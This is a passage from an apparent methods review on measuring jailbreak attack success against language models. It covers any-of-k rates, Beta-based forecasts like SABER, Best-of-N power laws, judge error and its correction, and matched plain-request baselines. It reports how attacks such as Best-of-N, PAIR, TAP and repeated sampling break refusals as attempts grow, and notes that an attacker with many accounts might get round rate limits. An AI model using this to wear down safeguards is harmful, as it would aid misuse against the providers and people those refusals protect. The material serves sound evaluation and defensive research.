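When k equals n, the unbiased estimator has only one possible set to use, so its estimate for each request is either 0 or 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore advises an n that is reasonably large relative to k. It also criticizes code benchmarks that set n to the number of tests run on a single program instead of the number of programs. The equivalent mistake in an attack test would be to take one response to each of 20 requests and treat them as 20 attempts at the same request.

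### When requests differ

That mistake is to assume that every request has the average p. This overstates the risk from repeated attempts, as the prompt-injection figures for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrated.

Both errors come from misestimating how much the success probability p varies between requests. For a given average p, more variation means a lower any-of-k rate. Using c/n for each request overstates the variation, because chance makes similar requests look different, so the result is too low. Using one average for all requests ignores the real variation, so the result is too high.

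A Beta distribution is a common model of the real differences in p between requests. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and its mean is α/(α + β). A small α puts many requests close to zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, for example, the mean is 10%, but half of the requests have a p below about 5%, and nearly a quarter have a p below 1%.

A request is still unbroken after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Multiplying the Beta density by this term just replaces β with β + k, so the average over all requests is a ratio of two beta functions, B(α, β + k) / B(α, β). This ratio equals the product

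β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

In the example, the probability that all ten attempts fail is 4.5/5 × 5.5/6 × … × 13.5/14 = 0.55. The any-of-10 rate is therefore 45%, compared with 65% if every request had p = 10%.

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt at a request fails, given that all earlier attempts failed. The first attempt succeeds on 10% of requests, the tenth on 3.6% of the requests where every earlier attempt failed, and the hundredth on 0.5%. The success rate falls because the easier requests have already been removed from the pool, not because any individual request has become harder.

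For large k, the product is close to Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the example, this is 2.06/√k.

| Attempts per request | Still unbroken, Beta(0.5, 4.5) | Approximation, 2.06/√k | Still unbroken if every p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 20% | 21% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 6.5% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 2.1% | practically zero |

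The unbroken share falls as a power of k because the requests that remain after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Under a Beta distribution, the share of such requests shrinks as k^(−α). With α = 0.5, halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts.

### Forecasting from a small test

Feng and colleagues turned this model into a forecasting method called SABER, which has three steps:

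1. Collect n responses to each request and count the harmful ones.
2. Find the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely.
3. Take the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts and multiply it by (n/k)^α to forecast the share unbroken after k.

In the example above, 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 20% × (100/1,000)^0.5, or about 6.4%, close to the exact 6.5%.

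The second step matters most for requests with no successes. If a request failed in all 100 attempts, a method that uses c/n would set p to zero and predict that the request will never succeed. SABER allows for the possibility that p is small but not zero, and that all 100 attempts failed by chance. It can also use different numbers of responses for different requests.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues combined three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges into 12 setups, each with the same 159 requests from HarmBench. In every setup, they collected 10,000 responses per request to get an accurate any-of-1,000 rate for comparison. They then tried to predict that rate from 100 randomly drawn responses per request. SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for predictions made by plugging c/n into the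 formula.

A much smaller test sometimes worked too. In one setup, SABER used ten responses per request to predict an any-of-50 rate of 93.1%, and the true rate was 93.3%. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to break a given share of requests. In three setups with 200 responses per request, its estimates for breaking 95% of requests were off by 4% to 19%.

The fitted α also explains why an attack that does better on one attempt can do worse over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own judge, α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the attack that makes random changes to the text. Ten times as many attempts would therefore cut the share of requests still unbroken by about 31% for ADV-LLM and 57% for the random-change attack. By 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had broken 75% of the requests and the random-change attack had broken 93%.

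These results are promising, but the comparison slightly favors SABER. Plugging in c/n is a weak alternative at this range, for the reason just given. The forecasts extended only ten times beyond the data, and the small samples came from the same pool of responses as the true rates, so the models could not have changed between the two. Both models were also modest, and Feng and colleagues say that cost kept them from testing the most expensive frontier models.

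SABER's errors were also mostly in the less safe direction. Its forecast of the any-of-1,000 rate was too low in nine of the 12 setups, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to underestimate. The largest error was 6 points, with a forecast of 82.5% against a true rate of 88.6%.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 setups, failed in two and was marginal in one. In some cases, the fit was poor because too many requests almost always failed or almost always succeeded. Forecasts could be accurate despite a poor fit, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points in the two setups that failed the test, but the 6-point miss came from the marginal one.

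A Beta distribution also implies that no request has p exactly zero, so the forecast always climbs towards 100%. A filter that reliably blocks some requests would break this assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest a version of the model in which a share π of requests can never succeed, but they did not test how well it forecasts. In that version, the any-of-k rate levels off at 1 − π.

### Where the power law comes from

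In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues had already found the pattern that SABER relies on. For most of the models they tested, attack success rose with the number of attempts along a smooth power law. This was puzzling because the chance that all k attempts at a single request fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power of k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle using Hughes and colleagues' data. For each request, the chance of remaining unbroken did fall exponentially with the number of attempts. The average followed a power law because some requests had tiny values of p and kept failing long after the others had succeeded. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the unbroken share falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves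 like p^(b − 1). A Beta distribution meets this condition with b = α, but only the distribution's shape near p = 0 matters when k is large.

This result also implies that the power law should fail when there is no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate. Against Llama 3 8B, the attack broke every request within the number of attempts allowed, and the success rate rose faster than a power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that repetition raised success slowly without an attack, but exponentially fast when a strong attack was used on a weaker model. In their explanation, the strong attack leaves even the safest requests with some minimum chance of success. A tester who fits a power law in such a case would underestimate the any-of-k rate at large k.

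Schaeffer and colleagues propose a forecasting method much like SABER's. They fit a distribution of p across requests, using the number of requests with no successes as evidence of how many have a p too low for the test to detect. They had to add a third parameter, a maximum value of p, because in most of their data even the easiest request succeeded on only 1% or 10% of attempts. On simulated data, their method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line to the success curve. On real data, they showed only that the two methods roughly agree when both use all the data, and the agreement was weaker for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems.

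Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power law arises partly because benchmark designers pick items with a spread of difficulty. If so, an exponent measured on HarmBench is weak evidence about the exponent for a different set of requests, and a tester who changes the set has to fit the model again.

Repeated sampling can raise success rates even for attacks that already put a lot of effort into improving one prompt. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report that adding it to such attacks raised their success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation.

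### Many different prompts, each sent once

A company about to release a model may instead worry that, among the enormous number of different prompts its users will send, one might work far better than any in the company's test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test with 1,000 or fewer prompts to try to predict how high p will be for the most dangerous prompt among, say, 100,000. Their forecasts depend on the prompts with the highest p, whereas SABER's depend on those with the lowest.

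Jones and colleagues estimate p for every prompt in the test, keep the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to this relationship and extend it. They can then use the top 1% and top 0.1% of prompts in a test of 1,000 to estimate p for the top 0.001%, roughly the worst prompt in 100,000.

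They tried this on older Claude models, with machine-written prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used a test of 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as close whether the truth was 0.1% or 10%, but a developer could still tell whether to expect a failure once in a thousand tries or once in a million. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

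In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues saved money by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, instead of sampling and judging responses. In a smaller experiment that was closer to an ordinary attack test, they sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest p would exceed one half.

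Both the ten highest values and the forecast depend on which prompts are in the test. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and "future" prompts from the same source and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. An attacker who learns from refusals and writes better prompts would not draw from that source.

Their method can also combine many small risks. If n different prompts each get one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across all n prompts. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high p. A developer who fixes only the few worst prompts may therefore leave much of the risk in place.

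### What the forecasts assume

All of these calculations require p to stay the same across attempts, so they don't apply to an attack that learns from each refusal or to a service that changes during the test. To measure the any-of-k rate for an attack that learns, evaluators have to run the whole attack repeatedly and count each full run as one trial.

The formulas also assume that the attacker can make all k attempts. SABER has no term for a provider that suspends an account after a series of harmful requests. In the Beta example, a limit of ten attempts per request would hold the success rate to 45%, compared with 93% for 1,000 attempts. A forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore best read as the risk if nobody intervenes, though an attacker with many accounts might get around such a limit. Blocking can also distort the test, because p will look lower than it is if the provider starts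 to reject everything from the tester's account.

Even if a request produced 100 harmless responses and no harmful ones in the test, its p could still be 0.1%, which would give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Researchers have to guess how many such requests there are, and how many can never succeed, from the shape of the distribution at higher values of p. This is harder if the judge occasionally labels a refusal as harmful, because some requests that can never succeed will then seem to have a small p.

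A tester with 100 responses per request can partly check the forecast by using only ten of them to predict the any-of-100 rate, then comparing the prediction with the measured rate. It is also worth running the forecast with and without the assumption that some share of requests can never succeed. If both versions fit the data equally well but give different rates for 10,000 attempts, the data can't show which is right, and the tester should report both.

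Independence is the easiest assumption to break by accident. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in its own comparison of two attacks, which sampled 100 responses per request for each attack. One attack changed its wording at random on every attempt, while the other used a fixed template and sent identical text all 100 times. Because the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the fixed-template attack's responses could vary only through small rounding differences from processing requests in batches, so its 100 attempts were effectively one attempt repeated.

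The unbiased estimator no longer described what an attacker could achieve in 100 tries, although nothing looked wrong in the responses because the model had produced every one of them. A request that the model complies with 10% of the time at temperature 1 might get a refusal every time at temperature 0. The estimated any-of-100 rate would then be zero when it should be almost 100%. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran the whole experiment.

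To check for this, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over all requests. After the repair, their main results scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The 1,000 greedy biographies of Feynman that Horace He collected, with 80 distinct texts, would have scored 0.08.

A low value should prompt a closer look, but it can also occur when a filter is working correctly and returns the same standard refusal each time it blocks a request. A high value doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, because a rounding difference late in a long answer makes two texts distinct without giving the model another chance to comply or refuse. The tester should also confirm that either the prompt or the sampling actually changes between attempts, as intended.

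## Judge error and how repetition magnifies it

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the judge is never wrong. A real judge labels a share s of harmful responses as harmful, and also labels a share f of harmless responses as harmful. A perfect judge has s = 100% and f = 0.

A judge may also be inconsistent, labeling the same text harmful on one reading and harmless on the next. If this happens only with borderline texts, the judge may still get the overall rate about right. Judging each text several times and averaging the verdicts reduces the inconsistency, but it doesn't correct errors the judge makes every time, such as mistaking a crime story for real instructions.

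### False positives accumulate

Any-of-k counting treats a request as broken if the judge labels at least one of k responses harmful. Suppose the model never complies with a request, but the judge wrongly flags each harmless response with probability f, independently of the others. The request then counts as broken with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of harmless responses flagged (f) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
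|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | practically 100% |

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would pass most quality checks. But over 100 attempts per request, it would report a successful attack on 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. Keeping that figure below 5% requires a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 harmless responses. To show with 95% confidence that a judge meets this standard, evaluators would have to check about 6,000 harmless responses and find no false positives.

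Missed harmful responses distort the any-of-k rate much less than false positives do, because the model usually produces another harmful response that the judge can catch. If p = 10% and the judge catches only 80% of harmful responses, the measured chance of success within 50 attempts is 98.5% instead of 99.5%. Missed responses distort the all-of-k rate more than false positives do, because a single miss makes a request fail the test. If a model complies with a request every time and the judge catches 95% of harmful responses, the request passes an all-of-20 test only 36% of the time.

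The table shows the worst case for a given average f. If the judge always flagged the responses to the same 1% of safe requests and never flagged the others, the any-of-100 rate would be only 1%. Real judges probably fall in between, since they rarely flag a plain refusal but may be inconsistent on responses that discuss the topic without helping.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious judge error can be in attack tests. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, used an automated judge to pick out responses that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of those. By the paper's counts, people agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The paper prints 78% next to that count, but it also reports that the lowest harm scores were the most common, which fits 22%.

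These errors inflated success rates most for attacks that rely on many tries. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request, had up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack under the judge's labels. Its rate fell to the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. This adjustment underestimates success on requests with several flagged responses, since only one has to be genuine. Even so, if 22% of flagged responses are genuine and the errors are independent, a request needs about 12 flagged responses for a 95% chance that at least one is genuine.

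The paper's main claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, comes from testing four other judges on responses that the first judge had already flagged. That sample leaves out the ordinary refusals that make up most of a test and are easy to label, but the claim does apply to the responses that count as successes. Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge was 54% accurate overall but 17% accurate on the responses that all three of the others had mislabeled.

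### Judges that contradict themselves

Monteuuis and colleagues also used their tests of four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) to measure how much a judge's inconsistency can change an ASR. They used two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as judges and counted a success only if the judge confirmed it k times in a row, with k set to 1, 5 or 10.

Going from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points when the judge's temperature was 0.5, but did not change it when the temperature was 0. Changing the judge's temperature would not have removed a decline caused by differences between the model's responses, so the decline came from the judge. The researchers had introduced the rule to find jailbreaks that work reliably, but here it mostly measured how consistent Llama Guard's verdicts were.

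The effect was largest with the judge at temperature 1, where the ASR of one attack fell from 86% with one verdict to 32% with ten. Fairly mild inconsistency in the judge could explain this. If each of the nine further verdicts agrees with the first 90% of the time, only 39% of the successes remain, which would lower the ASR from 86% to 33%.

The paper's conclusion attributes this 54-point drop to the judge's temperature alone, but its results describe a drop when the number of verdicts rose from one to ten. With a single verdict, a higher judge temperature changes some labels from harmful to harmless and others from harmless to harmful, so the ASR might hardly change. The evaluation set also seems to have had only ten prompts, the smaller of the two sizes the paper gives, because 86% and 32% are exactly 43 and 16 out of 50, the total for ten prompts with five seeds each.

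Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates the ASR. Their data don't establish this, because requiring ten "harmful" verdicts in a row is a very strict test. A judge that correctly flags a harmful response 90% of the time would flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so the lower rate could be further from the true ASR than the single-verdict rate is. Human labels are needed to determine which is closer.

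A majority vote is gentler. With five verdicts, that same response would get a harmful majority 99% of the time, and a harmless response that the judge flags 20% of the time would get one only 6% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the judge is wrong about a response more often than it is right. If it flags a harmless response 60% of the time, taking the majority of five verdicts raises the chance of a wrong label to 68%.

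*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found two problems with relying on a judge temperature of 0, although that approach seems simpler. The first is that a tester may not know what temperature the judge is using. aisev, an open-source safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute, called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the pass/fail verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time, roughly what a coin toss would produce.

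Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to judges from two providers and found that one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts under greedy decoding. Tamba had picked items close to the line between pass and fail, so the share in an ordinary test would be much lower. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested safety judges that choose the safer of two responses, also found that some changed their votes at temperature 0. It treats such a flip as a sign that the two responses are nearly tied, and recommends repeating the runs and averaging.

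Many newer judges can't be run at temperature 0. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated grading for student assignments, ran each of its graders five times on the same work. GPT-4.1, which accepts temperature 0, never changed its confidence labels. GPT-5, which at the time required a temperature of at least 1, changed 7.9% of them.

Averaging works well if a judge's scores are noisy but centered on the right value. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times each for how much they flattered the user. The typical spread (standard deviation) of one response's scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the responses equally well at every temperature, correlating at about 0.88 with the intended order. Attack tests usually turn scores into yes-or-no labels,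 so the same noise can change the label of any response near the cutoff.

### Correcting for known error rates

If s and f are known, a tester can estimate the true share of harmful responses from the share that the judge flagged. The judge flags a share s of the harmful responses and a share f of the rest, so

observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

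true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

For example, if the judge flags 20% of responses, with s = 90% and f = 5%, the true rate is 15/85, or about 17.6%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in a 1978 paper on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They show that the uncorrected rate is too high for attacks whose true success rate is below f/(f + 1 − s), which is 33% in this example, and too low for attacks above that threshold.

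The formula applies to the per-response rate. It does not work for an any-of-k rate with the same s and f, because a safe request's chance of at least one false alarm in k attempts is much higher than f.

Testers have to estimate s and f by comparing the judge's labels with human ones, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate approximately as

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²,

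where r is the observed rate in n responses, t is the corrected rate, and people have labeled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses. Suppose the 20% in the example came from 5,000 responses, and people labeled 100 responses of each kind. The 95% margin of error is then about 4.5 points, and the uncertainty in f accounts for most of it. More automated verdicts would barely help. Labeling 155 harmless and 45 harmful responses instead would reduce the margin to 4.0 points for the same effort. The formula treats the responses as independent, so the margin would be wider if many of them were repeats of the same requests.

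### When the correction gives an impossible answer

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is unusual in publishing its judge's error rates. Its judge, a combination of several models, missed 16.4% of the harmful responses in a human-labeled set and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones, so s = 83.6% and f = 37.9%. In the benchmark itself, the judge flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to attacks. The correction gives

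- plain requests: (11.08 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9) = −59%
- attacks: (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9) = −42%

With these error rates, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses even if none were harmful. It flagged far fewer in both conditions, so correcting for these error rates gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The judge's true false positive rate f in the benchmark can't have been above about 11% for plain requests or 19% for attacks.

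The likely reason is that the labeled responses were harder to judge. The set contained 859 responses generated with 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models, but no responses to plain requests. Two attacks were added to the benchmark too late to be included in the set. If the benchmark contained many more straightforward refusals, the judge would have made fewer false alarms there.

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the labeled set and the test contain different proportions of harmful responses. The proof requires s and f to be the same in both, so the judge's verdict must depend only on whether a response is harmful, not on how hard it is to classify. The MLCommons figures show that this condition can fail badly, even within one project.

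### What judge error does to a comparison

If s and f are the same for attacks and plain requests, f drops out when the tester subtracts one observed rate from the other:

observed difference = (s − f) × true difference.

The judge's errors then make the attack look less effective than it is. With s = 90% and f = 5%, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 17.

Because f drops out, a corrected difference can look believable even when the error rates are wrong. The MLCommons benchmark's observed difference is 7.57 points, and dividing it by 0.457 gives a believable 16.6 points. But the same error rates imply that the share of harmful responses was negative in both conditions. A tester should therefore correct each rate separately and check that both fall between 0 and 100% before looking at the difference.

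If a judge's error rates differ between conditions, the attack success rates can appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that 5% of responses are harmful in both conditions and the judge catches 90% of them, but that it wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses to plain requests and 10% of harmless responses to attacks. The observed rates are 6.4% and 14.0%, so an attack that did not increase the rate of harmful responses appears to add 7.6 percentage points. Such unequal errors are realistic because attacks often change the form of a response as well as its content. Attacks may produce stories, code or garbled text, which are harder to judge than an ordinary refusal. MLCommons warns that its judge's errors may differ between conditions and so may not cancel out.

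Using one set of error rates for both conditions can make the distortion worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference (Gemma minus Qwen) was entirely below zero. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen (s − f = 0.38) than Gemma (0.09). Because the correction divides by s − f, a small value magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's own.

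Estimating s and f separately for each model removed the bias but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the human labels on a sample of each model's responses, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on that sample. It correctly put Gemma ahead, although by about 15 points. When s − f is low or differs clearly between the things being compared, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result.

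### Validating the judge

The judge needs checking on responses from the test itself, in both conditions. The following procedure covers each of the errors described above:

1. **Label responses from both conditions by hand.** From the attack responses and the plain-request responses separately, draw a random sample of those the judge flagged and another of those it did not. Raters should see the original request but not the judge's verdict or, as far as possible, which condition the response came from.
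2. **Estimate each condition's rate from these labels.** Multiply the share of responses that the judge flagged by the proportion of them that people found harmful, then do the same for the unflagged responses and add the results. If the judge flagged 10% of responses, and people found 60% of the flagged and 1% of the unflagged sample harmful, the estimate is 6% + 0.9% = 6.9%. This needs no error rates from another dataset and can't be negative.
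3. **Judge identical texts repeatedly.** Send perhaps 100 responses from each condition to the judge ten times each, at the settings used in the test, and report how many got mixed verdicts. Larsen's check on identical responses found such contradictions even with a judge from a major developer. If they are common, use a majority vote for every response.
4. **Read the flagged responses to requests with a single success.** With f = 1% and 100 attempts, a completely safe request has a 37% chance of getting exactly one false alarm, so a single flag is very weak evidence.

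Two flags aren't conclusive either, since the same safe request has a 26% chance of getting two or more. If time allows, a reviewer can read each request's flagged responses in random order and stop at the first one that is truly harmful. This removes the judge's false positives from the any-of-k rate, but not its misses, so the result is a lower bound on what the attack achieved in those attempts. Plain requests need the same review, because false positives left in the baseline would make the attack look weaker than it is.

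More than one person should label at least some of the responses. For MLCommons, nine reviewers labeled the same 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was a violation, with a reliability score of 0.88, but a single reviewer labeled the other 819. For those 819, it is hard to tell a judge's error from one reviewer's unusual reading of the rules.

The choice of judge also affects how practical these checks are. Schwinn and colleagues report that sending harmful material to commercial models for judging often led to account suspensions. Testers can avoid this by hosting the judge themselves, which also lets them keep the same version throughout the test.

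## Measuring the baseline with plain requests

The baseline rate is the rate of harmful responses to plain requests. To measure it, a tester sends every request on the list without the attack and changes nothing else. Any other difference between the two conditions, such as a different judge or more tries, will look like an effect of the attack.

### What the control has to match

The plain requests and the attack need to share:

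- the list of requests
- the model version, system prompt and sampling settings
- any software that processes the text before it reaches the model
- the number of responses per request
- the judge and its settings
- the counting rule, such as any-of-k

Testers can easily overlook software that processes prompts before they reach the model. Some systems compress long inputs to save computation, and *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this alone can weaken refusals. Mistral 7B, a small open model, refused 42.9% of plain requests from AdvBench, but only 31.5% when an encoder compressed them first. If a service compressed only long inputs, it might compress the attack prompts but not the plain requests. The tester would then attribute the drop in refusals caused by compression to the attack.

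A baseline also depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests once each to Vicuna 7B, another small open model. The success rate was 30% according to their keyword rule, 4% according to their trained classifier and 24% according to the rubric judge, which was Qwen3-30B with written criteria. Comparing an attack's success rate under one judge with a baseline from another would be meaningless.

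An attack can look far more effective than it is if it gets more tries per request than the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks that tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but sent each plain request only once. For Llama 2 7B, the baseline was 31% and the best jailbreak scored 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge and a very high temperature, so 83% isn't a matched baseline either. But it suggests that extra tries and random sampling could account for most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage.

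It isn't always obvious how many responses an attack used. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request could generate up to 25 responses from the target model, but only the last five were candidates for the final verdict. A control with five plain responses matches the number of candidates, and one with 25 matches the maximum number generated. The larger control is better for deciding whether the attack is worth using, because someone who sent the plain request 25 times could read all 25 answers. It still doesn't account for the large amount of computation some attacks use to build their prompts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend counting that computation separately and reporting a single-response baseline alongside the matched one.

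### What each control isolates

Comparing an attack with the plain request measures the combined effect of everything the attack adds, including its length and format. This is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know how much more risk the attack creates, but it doesn't show which part of the attack causes the added risk.

A long jailbreak might work just because it surrounds the request with a lot of text. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) cites earlier findings that long, harmless context can erode a model's safety behavior by itself. A tester can check for this by putting the request in a harmless wrapper about as long as the attack. If the wrapped request succeeds as often as the attack, the attack's wording doesn't raise the success rate beyond what the added length does.

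The wrapper needs to be chosen with care because its content can affect the result. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of AI agents given long inputs, used several kinds of padding, including random tokens, unrelated texts and Wikipedia material on the subject of the task. It warns that related text may contain hints that help the model complete the task, or may discuss a subject such as fraud and make the model more likely to refuse. Using more than one kind of padding shows whether the choice affects the result.

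A baseline can also keep the attack's template but remove the part that is supposed to make the attack succeed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, did this for an attack that replaces letters with similar-looking characters. The attack's template contains a statement that the text is encoded and an instruction to work with it. They tested the full attack, the template around normal text, and plain requests, each with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The table gives the refusal rates for harmful requests, then for harmless ones.

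| Model | Plain request | Template only | Template and replaced letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

Under the attack, Llama refuses 98% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones, so it is no longer telling the two apart. In a test with only harmful requests, it would appear to handle the attack very well. The template causes most of this, since Llama refuses 83% of harmless requests even when their letters are unchanged. On Qwen, the template has almost no effect, and the replaced letters cause the problem.

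Mistral's results show why the plain request is still necessary. With no attack, Mistral fails to refuse 63% of harmful requests, and the template makes it refuse more often. An attack with a 60% success rate on Mistral might therefore have added nothing, although failing to refuse isn't the same as giving a harmful answer.

Harmless requests are also an easy way to test the judge. One judge that Zhang and colleagues tried labeled 61% to 70% of the answers to plain, harmless requests as successful jailbreaks. It was detecting whether the model had refused, so they reported refusal rates instead of attack success rates.

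### Output with no prompt at all

Before chat models were common, researchers measured "unprompted" harm more literally, by letting a model write without a request. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, only the marker that starts a new text. They collected 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens from each model and scored how likely each was to be toxic (rude or disrespectful) with Perspective API, an automated detector.

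They then estimated how the worst output depends on the number of tries. For each n, they drew n passages at random from a model's pool and recorded the highest toxicity score, then repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. For GPT-2, the highest score in 100 passages averaged 0.65. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 passages, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

Gehman and colleagues also reported what is now called an any-of-25 rate, counting a passage as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. For GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 was 33% with no prompt, 48% with non-toxic prompts and 88% with toxic ones. With no prompt, the input is the same every time, so each passage has the same probability p of being toxic, and a rate of 33% over 25 tries implies that p is about 1.6%. A single sample would therefore have been non-toxic about 98% of the time.

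This control measures what a model tends to write by default. It suits a model that continues text, but it is a poor baseline for a jailbreak, because a model given no request has nothing to refuse. Later work made more use of the prompts. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, found that the toxicity of the model's text closely followed that of the prompt.

### One hundred tries at each plain request

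In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published their test of Llama 2 7B, in which they tried each plain request 100 times. They took the 50 requests from AdvBench and ran the model in Ollama at the program's default temperature of 0.8. The table shows the other judges' results alongside the rubric judge's, and compares 100 tries with the single try in their main benchmark.

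| Judge | Success with one response | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Rubric judge | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

An answer could pass the keyword rule by refusing in other words or by making no sense.

The rubric judge's rates of 0% with one try per request and 50% within 100 tries are compatible. If every request had the same probability p of success on each try, a p of only about 0.7% would give a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. At that p, sending 50 requests once each would produce no successes 71% of the time.

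### Suppressed behavior or incoherent text

Nguyen and colleagues do not determine what explains the extra successes. Safety training may have made harmful answers rare without eliminating them, so more sampling eventually produces one. Alternatively, more sampling may just produce more incoherent text, some of which the judge misclassifies as harmful help. They did find incoherent answers that contained words from the request.

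Judge error could easily explain the result if the rubric judge read all 100 responses to each request. It would need to wrongly flag only 0.7% of them, independently, to report success on half the requests. However, the paper's description is ambiguous, and the judge may have read only one response per request, picked by a separate scoring model. In that case, it would have had to be wrong about half of the picked responses to produce the same result.

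The manual review supports the first explanation. An author found at least one success for about 42% of requests and mostly agreed with the rubric judge about the cases it flagged. This suggests that many of the successes were real, but the evidence is weak because it depends on one person's judgment, and the paper calls the review informal.

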